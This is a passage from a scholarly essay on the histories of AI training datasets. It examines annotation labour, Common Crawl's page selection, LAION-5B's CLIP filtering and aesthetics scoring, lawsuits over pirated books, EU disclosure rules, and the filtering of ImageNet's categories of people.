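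Miceli and colleagues found that annotators had little room to apply their own preconceptions, which is where earlier research had mostly looked for the source of biased labels. In one project, the Sofia company labelled faces for a client developing face recognition for mobile phones. The client emailed instructions asking for each person's sex, age group and ethnicity, with seven choices for ethnicity: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and Afroamerican. The annotators had no label for people from their own part of the world, unless "Caucasian" was meant to include them.

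None of them objected. Ali, who managed the project, said it was the one "nobody asked me about". When the interviewer asked how anyone could tell from a photograph whether a woman was over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said everything was clear. Eva, the company's founder, said that when in doubt they usually followed the client's interpretation, which was usually "the one that makes sense".

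In Buenos Aires, an annotator's question went to a reviewer, then a team leader, then the quality department and finally the client. One reviewer, Elisabeth, remembered being certain of her reading of some instructions until the client told her team it was all wrong. She concluded that she had been mistaken. Managers and annotators defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

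A third project comes close to an experiment, because this time the client left the categories to the annotators. A large local company asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles entering a petrol station. The annotators began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then added pick-ups and others, and argued over whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own class. They found the freedom uncomfortable. Nati, the quality analyst, said that "we try to guess what the client would value the most". The client had given the same job to several companies and planned to hire the best, so a wrong guess could lose the team the contract.

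Miceli and colleagues call this symbolic power, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose meanings that people then accept as legitimate and natural. The fieldwork also refines the claim of Denton, Hanna and their colleagues that ImageNet's creators took the meaning of a picture to be self-evident. The annotators in Sofia found their labels self-evident, but the students in Jaton's laboratory knew that theirs were not. The assumption may therefore be strongest among people who receive the categories ready-made, as ImageNet's crowdworkers did. Such people may also not know what the categories are for. Ali, for example, did not know the purpose of another project's labels for pictures of damaged cars, and did not ask.

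The researchers chose these companies partly because they expected clear hierarchies there and thought that tensions over power would be more prominent among vulnerable workers, so their finding of hierarchy is not very surprising. The founder of the Sofia company selected the interviewees there, most of whom spoke limited English. An interviewee who said "Everything is clear" might have been unable to describe a subtle judgement in a third language, or unwilling to say more about his employer's project. The researchers also did not compare labels made under different instructions, which would have shown how much the client's wording affected the labels.

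### Inquiries led by data workers

One answer to such problems is to let the workers ask the questions. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues (2025) explain how they organised such a project, which they modelled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Between 2023 and 2025, 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Syria, Venezuela and Germany, chose their own research questions and interviewed or surveyed their colleagues. The organisers trained them and paid them 35 euros an hour, the wage of an entry-level researcher in Germany. The project produced 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films.

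Many of the pieces on the Data Workers' Inquiry website deal with content moderation, which the organisers count as data work because moderators' decisions are also used to train detection systems. Several concern annotation directly, including a report by Roukaya al-Hammada on Syrian refugees who annotate data in Lebanon and a film by Yasser Yousef Alrayes, a student and annotator in Syria, on how poorly such workers are trained. In another report, Alexis Chávez describes how Amazon Mechanical Turk pays some workers in gift cards instead of money, which makes them more dependent on the platform. ImageNet's creators used the same platform, but their texts give readers no reason to ask in what form workers were paid.

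Workers can reach colleagues who would not talk to a visiting academic. But the organisers recruited only people already involved in organising, partly because these people would know how to handle the risks. The inquiries are therefore good evidence that a practice exists, but they don't reliably show how many workers experience it or mind it. Measures to protect the workers also make the inquiries harder to check. For example, three moderators in Germany who worked on Meta's platforms had signed strict non-disclosure agreements. They made their podcast under pseudonyms, with distorted voices, and in German so that their accents in English would not identify them.

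Data workers have also written academic research. Five of those who wrote *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (Kypraiou, Kgomo and colleagues, 2025) belong to the African Content Moderators Union. One of them, a former TikTok moderator, has since led an inquiry into the collection of biometric data from workers. In *Just Send us Pictures of Your feet* (Oyange, 2026), he argues that the worker's body has become raw material. Tech Policy Press' *Data work is too secretive big tech should be held accountable* describes a 2024 project that offered workers in Brazil, Colombia and Mexico 2 to 20 dollars for ten videos of a child. In such cases, the roles of annotator, creator and person depicted, which a genealogist would normally treat separately, begin to overlap.

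Workers on another project described there were not told where the documents they submitted would end up. According to the Dutch research organisation SOMO, Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation services they had used for their AI models, so SOMO had to piece together the chain of suppliers from news reports, union statements and company publications. Academics who gain access also accept limits. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang described how a small team in Sofia sorted faces by ethnicity, but they had signed an agreement not to name the client, so their readers cannot find out which phones the labels were for.

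## Tracing web-scale and undisclosed training data

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang could not name the client in Sofia, but they could read its list of ethnic categories and talk to the people who applied it. Historians studying the largest training sets have neither kind of evidence. The creators of these datasets copy billions of texts and pictures from the web and use programs to discard most of them. Nobody labels the rest by hand, as crowdworkers did for ImageNet, because a model can learn by predicting the next word of a text or by matching a picture with the words beside it.

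Web-scale datasets are too large for anyone to read through. LAION-5B, released in 2022, has 5.85 billion captioned pictures. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp calculate that looking at each one for a second would take 781 years of full-time work.

A historian of a web-scale dataset has to study decisions such as which pages a program copies, which model scores them and what score is high enough for inclusion. People still make these decisions, but a single number in a program can determine what happens to millions of items. Researchers can trace some of these numbers for Common Crawl and LAION-5B because enough evidence is public. For many commercial models, the best evidence comes from lawsuits.

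### How Common Crawl chooses pages

Common Crawl is a small American non-profit organisation, founded in 2007, that copies billions of web pages and gives the copies away. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) adapts Denton and colleagues' genealogical approach to study Common Crawl. In mid-2023, Baack interviewed its director and its main crawl engineer for about 40 minutes each. He also read the organisation's website, mailing list posts, the engineer's slides and published interviews with its founder, Gil Elbaz.

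Elbaz had left Google in 2007, worried that its data would make it a "monopoly of innovation". Common Crawl's stated mission is to give small companies and individuals the kind of data that only large search engines had. This helps explain why its staff leave hate speech in the archive. The director told Baack that a researcher might want to measure how common hate speech is in a particular country, so users should do their own filtering. The same policy makes the archive a poor source for a chatbot until someone filters it.

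The evidence about Elbaz's motives is weaker than it appears. He made the remark in a 2019 interview, and Baack points out that it leads up to an account of Factual, a for-profit data company Elbaz founded in 2008. The director had been in the job for only a few months. In the longer report, *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024), Baack adds that Common Crawl commented on the text before publication.

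Baack is on firmer ground when he explains how the crawl selects pages, because the engineer had worked on the method. From 2013 to 2016, Common Crawl relied mainly on lists of web addresses donated by other organisations, especially the search start-up blekko, which IBM bought in 2015. As donations dwindled, it needed an automatic way to find good pages. Simply following links leads a crawler into spam, so since 2017 it has ranked domains by harmonic centrality. The score of a domain x is

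H(x) = Σ 1 ÷ d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. If three domains link to a site directly and two more can reach it in two steps, its score is 3 + 2 × ½, or 4. A higher score makes Common Crawl more likely to visit a domain and to copy more of its pages. The program also favours addresses it hasn't visited recently. It has no fixed minimum score, and adjusts the threshold until it has filled a monthly quota of three to five billion pages. In August 2023 it was choosing from a database of 25 billion addresses.

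Baack argues that this method makes the sites of digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. He did not measure the effect, but Ostendorff (2026), a researcher at Common Crawl, has since tested something close to it in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*. The study simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the available pages. The crawler reached 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk) when it visited the most central sites first, and 422 when it visited sites in random order. This gives Baack's concern some support, though domain endings are a crude measure of whose writing is on the web.

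The same simulation shows how badly an old decision can fit a new use. Common Crawl adopted centrality largely to avoid spam, several years before developers of language models became its main users. In the simulation, the centrality method found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many "high-quality" pages as random order, depending on which classifier judged them. A crawler that already knew which sites were best would have found 4 to 8 times as many. "Quality" here means only that a classifier expects a page to be useful for training. Foucault's warning against reading a thing's present purpose back into its emergence applies closely here.

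Common Crawl has a policy of not curating the web, but it came to make an exception for spam. In a 2011 blog post, the organisation questioned whether it should remove spam, since someone building a spam filter would need examples. By 2023, its staff were manually keeping the crawler out of networks of junk pages because a single network could otherwise fill most of a crawl.

Despite these limits, the archive has become a standard. Baack found that at least 30 of 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 had used a filtered version of it. The organisers of BigScience, an international project to build an open language model, included a filtered version because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. Researchers also use the archive to represent the web itself. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) calls it the "best available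 operationalization of the crawlable web". That may well be true even though, as the engineer told Baack, the archive holds a "very, very small" part of what exists.

### Filters, figures and deletions

Developers who filter Common Crawl add their own choices. The research group EleutherAI trained a classifier to recognise pages like those in OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Reddit users' votes therefore helped to determine what counted as good writing. EleutherAI then set the similarity threshold to get a dataset of "the size we needed", so how strictly it applied that standard depended on how much data it wanted.

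Published figures about such datasets also need careful reading, because they can measure different things. Baack writes that Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the tokens (words or parts of words) for GPT-3, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. The *New York Times*, in its 2023 lawsuit against OpenAI, put Common Crawl's share of the training mix at 60 per cent, according to Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 supports both figures. Common Crawl made up most of the text the developers collected, but they repeated some smaller sources, such as Wikipedia, more often during training, which reduced Common Crawl's share of the mix.

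The archive's search tools can also give misleading results. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that articles Common Crawl had agreed to remove were still in its files. Common Crawl's executive director replied in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that nobody can edit the files after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public tools. A search that returns "no captures" therefore doesn't show that the archive lacks a page, and a historian has to open the files to check.

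Both sides in this dispute wrote with lawyers in mind. In June 2026 a trade body for American publishers sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter, which Tobitt saw, accusing it of possibly misleading statements about deletion. Skrenta denies lying to publishers and says donations from AI companies cover a small part of the organisation's needs. Tobitt names OpenAI and Anthropic among the donors. Common Crawl's accounts would show whether the companies' share was small, but not whether the money influenced anyone.

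Common Crawl now quotes Baack's 2024 Mozilla study in its own publicity about its role in AI. A historian who cited both the study and the publicity as evidence of the archive's importance would be counting one source twice.

### One picture's route into LAION-5B

LAION is a German non-profit that Christoph Schuhmann, a high school teacher, founded in 2021. It built LAION-5B from Common Crawl, and Stability AI used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The examples Buschek and Thorp reproduce include a picture captioned "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear".

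The caption began as alt text, which a site's owner can attach to a picture so that software can read it aloud to blind visitors. Owners also write alt text to attract search engines, which may be why this caption includes a brand name. Under 40 per cent of pictures on the web have alt text, and LAION left out the rest, so pictures from sites that encourage or generate alt text are common in the dataset. It includes nearly 155 million picture-caption pairs from Pinterest, 140 million from the shop platform Shopify, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing slides.

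*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION collected pictures and their alt text from pages that Common Crawl had copied. LAION's program found the image tags and alt text in the archive's metadata. A language detector sorted the alt text into English, another language or no clear language. About 300 rented computers then downloaded the pictures themselves from the web. The program dropped a picture and its alt text if the text had fewer than five characters or the picture was smaller than 5 kilobytes.

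The decisive step used CLIP, a model from OpenAI that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers, a and b. The program calculated how closely the lists agreed:

s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|).

The score s is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.28 if the text was in English and at least 0.26 otherwise. This filter removed about 90 per cent of the roughly 50 billion pairs.

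The sunglasses passed, but with a score of 0.27 the result would have depended on the language detector. That score was too low for a caption labelled as English but high enough for one labelled as having no clear language. The detector was often wrong. It labelled 34 million captions as Luxembourgish, a language with about 300,000 speakers, but Buschek and Thorp found that the ones they looked at were mostly in English or another language.

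The cut-off mattered even more. Buschek and Thorp counted 937,489,831 pairs, or 16 per cent of the dataset, within 0.01 of the minimum score. Other datasets used different cut-offs. According to *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), LAION's earlier dataset, LAION-400M, used 0.3. DataComp, a later project, kept the top 30 per cent of its pairs, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with another. A score of 0.27 can therefore mean different things even in two versions of the same model.

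CLIP compares each picture with its caption, so Buschek and Thorp go too far when they write that what the images contain "plays no role at all" in what stays. The comparison doesn't measure whether a picture is worth having, and it scores some kinds of pictures higher than others, though nobody seems to have chosen which. The highest scores went mostly to pictures that contain writing, such as a slide whose caption repeats its title.

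People made all of these choices, including the choice to let a model do the sorting. Schuhmann and colleagues explain that they used an older, smaller version of CLIP throughout because OpenAI had not released the larger ones when they started, and they wanted to be consistent. LAION's team had to defend a model and two numbers, rather than defending each picture as a museum curator would.

LAION's dataset is hard to trace in two places: the pairs it rejected and the model it used to filter them. LAION published only the image-text pairs that passed its CLIP filter, so Buschek and Thorp could count the pairs just above the threshold but not those just below it. Common Crawl and CLIP are both public, so someone could in principle repeat the filtering, but LAION stored only image URLs, and many images on the web disappear. CLIP itself was trained on 400 million pairs that OpenAI has never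 released, so LAION's open dataset depends on undisclosed data.

### Whose taste decides what is beautiful

LAION also scored its English pairs for beauty, using a model trained on people's ratings called the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, and released subsets of the best-scoring pictures. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the predictor's origins through what they call trace ethnography, which reconstructs people's work from the records they leave online. They read code, a blog post and dataset descriptions, and searched LAION's chat server, where they found a link to a ten-minute video that no search engine lists.

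In the video, Schuhmann says that he chose the model's design from "visual inspection" and the mix of training data by his "subjective taste". He asks for volunteers to prepare the data again because he had "some ugly code somewhere" and can no longer find it. As with MNIST, the creator of an influential dataset had lost the exact procedure for making it, this time within months.

The ratings came from three groups. Members of an English-language photography contest site rated 255,530 photographs, about 60 per cent of the pictures used. A group of 294 AI enthusiasts rated 146,372 computer-generated pictures, and the 50 most active members gave 87.4 per cent of that group's ratings. Eighteen LAION volunteers rated the remaining 26,730 pictures, which had logos.

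Buschek and Thorp conclude that Midjourney, an image generator tuned on one of these subsets, owes its look to a few "esoteric nerds" and a 65-year-old engineer in Wisconsin, one of the contest site's busiest reviewers. This conclusion is more plausible for the enthusiasts than for the photographers, because contest photographs averaged about 210 ratings each, so no single reviewer could move a score far, while most of the other pictures had only one rating. Buschek and Thorp also call the subset with 600 million pictures the smallest, but Taylor and colleagues describe one with about 625,000.

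To see which images the predictor scores highly, Taylor and colleagues ran it on other collections and counted the works that scored at least 6.5 out of 10, a common standard for high quality. 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, reached that score, as did one of 762 by Picasso. Of 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York, 177 reached it, and none of those came from the department of African, ancient American and Oceanian art.

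Taylor and colleagues call this an imperial gaze, but part of it may have a simpler explanation. Only one of the museum's 37,709 images from the department of European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5, so the predictor seems to give low scores to photographs of objects, wherever the objects come from. Since most of its training pictures were contest photographs, one might expect it to favor realistic flat images. Nobody has trained the predictor on other ratings to see whether it would still favor them.

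### What lawsuits have revealed about books

Common Crawl and LAION publish their data, so investigators can check what their staff say against it. Many companies stopped describing their training data in the early 2020s. OpenAI, for example, gave no details for GPT-4, citing competition. Copyright lawsuits have since forced some companies to hand over internal messages.

The fullest account so far concerns Anthropic, which a group of authors sued in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. William Alsup, a federal judge in San Francisco, described how the company had obtained its books in a June 2025 order. Early in 2021 one of its founders, Ben Mann, downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June Mann downloaded at least five million more from the pirate site Library Genesis, and in July 2022 the company took at least two million from another pirate site. In February 2024 it hired Tom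 Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project, to obtain "all the books in the world". It then bought millions of printed books, many second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the ones Anthropic had bought were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Anthropic later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion.

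Two days after Alsup's order, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court described in *Kadrey v. Meta* how Meta had tried to license books and then abandoned the plan. Its staff had discussed spending up to $100 million but found that publishers often did not hold the necessary rights. After the question reached Mark Zuckerberg, the company used Library Genesis instead. ImageNet's genealogists knew of its abandoned plans mainly from what its creators later chose to tell. The Meta messages are better evidence than an anniversary talk because employees wrote them to one another at the time, without historians in mind.

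But lawyers chose which messages to put before the court, and the judges described what they needed to decide whether the copying was lawful. That decision depends heavily on how a company got its books and much less on why its staff thought some books were better than others for training, and the orders contain little about the staff's reasons. Companies can also ask the court to keep documents sealed, and a settlement usually ends the search for more.

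Legal criteria shaped the list of works in the Anthropic settlement. The list has roughly 480,000 titles, although Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million files. Some files were duplicates, and the settlement covered only books with a timely registration at the US Copyright Office. A historian who used the list to study which languages or countries the books came from would partly be measuring who registers books in the United States.

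Complaints are weaker evidence than court orders because they contain what one side hopes to prove, but historians can still use them as leads. Bryant (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued for Mass Copyright Infringement by News Publisher Coalition* that a coalition of news publishers sued the two companies in June 2026. Canadian publishers had sued Anthropic by early November, according to Tobitt (2026) in *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*. Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that the *New York Times* and a group of regional newspapers accused the browser company Brave of being a "dealer" that sells scraped news to AI developers. If the newspapers are right, a list of the sites that a developer's own crawler had visited would miss part of the developer's training data.

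### What the EU requires companies to disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Act says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", mainly to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

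The European Commission published a form for these summaries in July 2025. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and say whether they licensed data, used their customers' data or trained on the output of other models. If they scraped the web, they must describe their crawlers, give the collection dates and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content taken. Small companies can list fewer domains.

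Such a summary would settle some questions that Baack had to leave open, such as whether the developers of a given model had used Common Crawl. It would be much less useful for finding out how they selected the data. The form gives only three ranges for the amount of text, and the middle one runs from a billion tokens to ten trillion. Developers report what they did to respect copyright holders' objections and remove illegal content, but they don't have to explain how they filtered for quality. If LAION had trained a model on its own dataset, it could have completed the form without mentioning the CLIP cut-off of 0.28.

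The list of domains also favours large sites. If a developer scraped ten million domains, nine million would not appear, and the owner of a small site could not tell from the summary whether its pages were in the training set. Companies fill in the form themselves, knowing that copyright holders will read it, so they have a reason to disclose only what it requires. The form does at least have the same questions for every developer, unlike court cases.

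### Working from the surrounding record

A genealogist can often explain how a training set came about without having the data. Baack used two interviews and some old posts to learn why Common Crawl ranks sites by centrality, and the court orders show how Anthropic and Meta obtained books that no outsider can inspect as training data. In both cases the question was what people did and what else they had considered. Letters, code and testimony are the natural sources for answering it.

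Showing how a decision changed a dataset's contents usually requires some access to the data or to the tools used to select it. Ostendorff needed pages from the archive to measure what selecting by centrality leaves out. Buschek and Thorp needed the scores, but not the pictures, to find 937 million pairs near the cut-off. LAION has since taken the dataset offline, so a new investigator would have to rely on copies or on the figures Buschek and Thorp published. Taylor and colleagues could have shown without the predictor that it had few raters, but they needed it to show that it scores street scenes higher than Picasso's work.

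The public record of undisclosed training data also depends on who can sue the developers. Authors and newspapers own copyrights and can pay lawyers, so historians now know a good deal about how developers obtained books and news. People whose forum posts or family photographs ended up in the same training sets seldom sue, so court records contain far less about that material.

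## What follows from knowing a dataset's history

Anthropic took millions of books from pirate sites, but a pirated novel contains the same words as a bought one. To conclude from the piracy that the books made poor training data would be to commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true or a thing is good by where it came from. A historian who judges a dataset by how people made it risks the same mistake.

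The American philosopher Nancy Fraser argued in the 1980s that Foucault attacked modern institutions without saying by what standard he found them wrong. A history of ImageNet could criticize the dataset in the same way, even if every fact in it were correct.

### Where a category came from and whether it is sound

*Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (Srinivasan, 2019) explains the fallacy with an argument by the early Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who held that the Greeks pictured their gods as human only because the Greeks themselves were human, and that horses, if they could draw, would draw gods like horses. The gods might still look human, even though the argument seems to count against Greek religion.

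Judging work by its origins can do harm. Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen named the genetic fallacy in 1934. Four years later Hans Reichenbach, who had lost his post in Berlin in 1933, separated how someone arrives at a theory from whether the theory is justified. According to Srinivasan, he apparently did so to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin".

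ImageNet's labels "whippet" and "kleptomaniac" both come from WordNet, so their source can't be what is wrong with the insulting one. To show that the insulting label is invalid, meaning that it doesn't describe what the picture shows, a critic has to look at the picture.

Only a dataset's history can establish whether the people in its photographs agreed to their use, because that is a fact about the past. Lyons distinguishes constructed datasets from scraped ones, and only constructed datasets come with a clear record of consent. Whether people consented is a separate question from whether the labels are valid. A picture labelled "beekeeper" may well show a beekeeper who never gave permission, while the women in JAFFE gave permission but were only posing the emotions on their labels.

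Claims about justice, such as those about crowdworkers' pay, need a moral standard as well as facts, so they are more exposed to Fraser's objection. The genetic fallacy is mainly a threat to arguments about validity.

### The missing standard

Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, describes the dispute that Fraser started. Fraser thought Foucault claimed to be neutral while taking sides, and gave no grounds for preferring struggle to submission. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas added that Foucault's method defeats itself. If a claim to truth is only its effects in a contest for power, so are Foucault's own claims, and a reader has no reason to believe him over a prison governor.

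Habermas's objection does little to undermine histories of datasets, because a historian can establish that crowdworkers checked ImageNet's pictures without holding any theory about truth and power. Fraser's objection is harder to answer. If a historian proves that ImageNet's creators used WordNet because it was readily available and covered most English nouns, a reader who sees nothing wrong with convenience will find nothing to object to. Denton, Hanna and their colleagues avoid the charge of false neutrality by declaring their ethical aims, but they still have to defend those aims on other grounds.

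Colin Koopman replies, in Lorenzini's summary, that genealogy turns a settled practice back into a problem by showing how people put it together. This makes change easier to imagine but doesn't establish which change to make. The version of ImageNet in its creators' 2009 paper, for example, had no branch for people. This shows that a large image dataset doesn't have to classify people, but not that the creators were wrong to add the branch later.

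Lorenzini thinks this reply concedes too much. In his view, genealogy also recovers the history of people who resisted an arrangement through what Foucault called counter-conduct. Their resistance shows that people had already found other ways to live or think. Recovering this history also helps create a political "we" that includes them, and so commits people now to continue their struggle in some form.

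The closest parallel for ImageNet's categories is the librarians' campaign that got the Library of Congress to stop filing books on gay subjects under abnormal sexual relations. The campaign shows someone who finds herself under an insulting label that users of a classification have forced its owners to change it. But people have also resisted vaccination and school desegregation, and few readers would feel bound to continue those struggles. The librarians' campaign commits a reader to something only if she thinks they were right, which depends on her view of how people deserve to be treated. Lorenzini's argument explains how history can move someone who already holds such a view, but not why she should hold it.

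### When the procedure could not tell

A belief's origin may still bear on its validity when the process that produced it did not tend to produce true beliefs. Srinivasan calls this "alethic indifference". If I learn that I believe something only because of wishful thinking, I seem to lose my justification for it, even if it is true.

ImageNet's labels for people fit this description quite well. Search engines in 2009 found pictures mostly by their captions and tags. *Towards Fairer Datasets*, by the ImageNet team, reports that annotators lean towards "yes" when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. Kaiyu Yang, the lead author, attributes this to the pressure workers feel to pick some images when they have to pick the correct ones from a large set (Sharlach, 2020, *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*). The answer for "Burmese cat" still depends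 largely on the cat, but a picture doesn't show whether someone is a kleptomaniac, so the workers would have voted the same way whether or not the woman on the beach towel stole things. Their votes therefore give no reason to think that she is a kleptomaniac, and there is no other reason to think so, though this doesn't prove that she isn't one.

Srinivasan doubts that arguments of this kind can show that people lack knowledge. She thinks the most promising version is that a belief falls short of knowledge if the method behind it could easily have led to a false one. But it is hard to decide what the method was. A critic might tell a feminist that she holds her beliefs only because of her political education. She will reply that she reached them by reflecting on women's experience, and that people with opposite beliefs used a worse method. Neither can settle what her method was without assuming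 an answer to the question they disagree about. The argument may also undermine itself, because whether a philosopher believes this principle depends on where and when she trained.

The same difficulty arises with ImageNet. Its labelling was excellent by the creators' own accuracy check if it counts as one procedure, but if labelling animals and labelling characters were separate procedures, the second was hopeless. Here, though, people can check the labels independently, by asking a cat breeder about the cats and the woman herself whether she steals. Alethic indifference is therefore a better argument against labels than against moral or religious beliefs. Even so, most of the evidence against a label comes from the independent check, and the history helps mainly by suggesting which categories to check.

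Srinivasan would rather ask how our ways of representing the world affect it. In a related argument, *History and the Critique of Social Concepts* accepts that many genealogical arguments commit the genetic fallacy, but attributes this to the assumption that a claim deserves criticism only if it is false. The ImageNet category "Bahamian", for example, would be flawed even if every label in it were correct. Most of its pictures show people in traditional costume, because search engines return the most distinctive images and workers agree on those most readily. A model trained on it would therefore fail to recognise most Bahamians in everyday clothes.

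### Who removed ImageNet's pictures of people

The best-known consequence of criticising a dataset is that ImageNet's creators removed most of its pictures of people. Several accounts credit the removal to ImageNet Roulette, a website that applied ImageNet's labels to visitors' photographs. On 23 September, Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images after art project*, presented the removal as following the project. A week later, Yalcinkaya (2019), in *Viral AI selfie app gets thousands of racist images pulled from internet*, said outright that the project caused it.

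The dates rule out most of this. In the web version of *Towards Fairer Datasets*, the ImageNet team says that it began work on 1 September 2018 and in January 2019 disabled downloads of everything except the contest categories. The critics, Crawford and Paglen, confirm the January date in their own essay. They noticed that from then on about 1.2 million photographs of people were no longer available on Stanford's servers, and that the site said it was under maintenance. The team submitted its paper for review in August. Crawford and Paglen's exhibition opened on 12 September, the team published its plans on the 17th, and Roulette spread on Twitter that week.

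Roulette therefore cannot have caused the January removal or the study. It could have affected when the team spoke up, since five days after the exhibition opened, the team published a summary of a paper that was still under review. *Computer vision in tactical AI art* (2024) calls the claim that Roulette prompted the removals "purely conjectural" and notes that the team's statement doesn't mention the project. The claim is conjectural, but the omission is weak evidence against it, because creators under attack have an obvious reason not to credit their critics. The statement now opens by saying that its five authors alone initiated and carried out the work. The same paragraph mentions the paper's 2020 publication, so someone revised the opening after the controversy.

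The *ImageNet Roulette* website claimed less than the newspapers did. It applauded the ImageNet team for "taking the first step". It also said the team was acting after leaving ImageNet unchanged for ten years, although Crawford and Paglen's essay had just described images disappearing from it in January.

Crawford and Paglen may have influenced the filtering study earlier, since they had been studying such datasets for two years. In their essay, they thank Olga Russakovsky, who co-wrote the filtering study, among the people who had helped or talked with them. The two groups evidently had some contact, but the acknowledgement does not show when they talked or who influenced whom. The influence of audits is easier to document because the filtering team cites them. One audit found that models trained on the contest images made mistakes that matched racial stereotypes, and others found that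 most of the images came from Europe and the United States.

The team gave the public no explanation for eight months. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student at Waterloo, told Barber that he had asked for the data earlier in 2019, received no reply and assumed that the old website had technical problems. Paglen objected to both the silence and the removal, because researchers lost the official copy while others survived on people's computers. Judging by the dates, Roulette deserves credit for publicity, and Sharlach wrote for Princeton, where several of the team worked, that it "brought increased attention" to the problem.

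### Two filters for people

The filtering study also helps to show that the creators had looked for offensive categories, which Crawford and Paglen could not tell from the files. In 2009 the creators removed every category that WordNet's definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur". A definition of "kleptomaniac" doesn't need any of those words, so a filter of this kind would have missed it, along with any insult that WordNet's editors hadn't marked.

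Ten years later, the team replaced this filter with two that relied on people's judgement. In the first, twelve graduate students read the category names and flagged as "unsafe" any that were offensive in themselves, such as slurs, or that could offend when applied to a person, such as religions. In the second, crowdworkers rated the remaining categories from 1 to 5 for "imageability", a psychology term for how easily a word calls up a mental picture. The team discarded all ratings from workers who did badly on twenty test questions with obvious answers. The median score was 2.60, and the team recommended keeping categories that scored at least 4.

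| | Categories of people | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Kept | 158 | 133,697 |

The two filters apply different standards. In the web version, the team also reports imageability ratings for the "sensitive" categories, and 219 categories scored above 4. The team must have removed at least 61 of these because they could offend, even though people found them easy to picture. A critic concerned only with validity would have had no reason to remove them.

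Imageability is also an imperfect test of validity, as the team admits. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, perhaps because raters thought of their own daughters, though a photograph can't show whose daughter someone is. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36, probably because few raters knew the word "cotter". The cut-off of 4 excluded "bookworm" at 3.77 and kept "cashier" at 4.20, and the team left other researchers free to change it.

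The team then tested whether a model would classify pictures in imageable categories more accurately. It took 143 safe categories with at least 1,000 pictures each, trained a standard neural network on 700 pictures from each category, validated it on 100 and tested it on 200. The network correctly classified 63.8 per cent of the pictures in imageable categories and 53.0 per cent in the others. The correlation between a category's imageability score and the network's accuracy was weak, at 0.23, so imageability accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

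"Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, was an exception. It scored 2.5, yet the network was right 89 per cent of the time. Many of the pictures showed old artefacts, some with no person in them, and the network could easily tell these from photographs of people. A developer would need to know the history of the labels to understand this result, because the accuracy alone would make "ancient" look like one of the best categories of person in the dataset.

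The team also had crowdworkers record the apparent gender, skin colour and age of people in 100 pictures from each of 139 categories. Women, people with dark skin and people over 40 were under-represented in most categories. In Sharlach's example, "programmer", perhaps 90 per cent of the people pictured were men, while about 20 per cent of American programmers are women. The team designed a tool that would remove pictures to reach whatever balance a user requested. Yang told Sharlach that the team did not want to say which balance was correct. Fraser's objection applies here, because knowing how ImageNet's pictures of programmers came to be mostly of men does not settle whether a dataset should match the American workforce, match some other country's, or show men and women equally often.

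ImageNet (2021) announced on 11 March that the team had removed the 2,702 filtered categories from the full dataset. That number is probably a mistake, because the figures in the study add up to 2,674, and Luccioni and Crawford also found 2,674 fewer categories when they compared the old and new versions. They found 1,043,587 fewer images, which is exactly the sum of the two groups the study proposed to remove. In September 2019, the team had planned to delete only about 600,000.

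### What the cleaned version still contains

Images from many of the removed categories stayed in the dataset because they also had other labels. Luccioni and Crawford found 25,593 such images. Some pictures from "cover girl", for instance, remained under "G-string". Among the 158 surviving categories, "rapper" contained only Black men, and "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" included people dozing on trains and in parks, apparently unaware of the camera.

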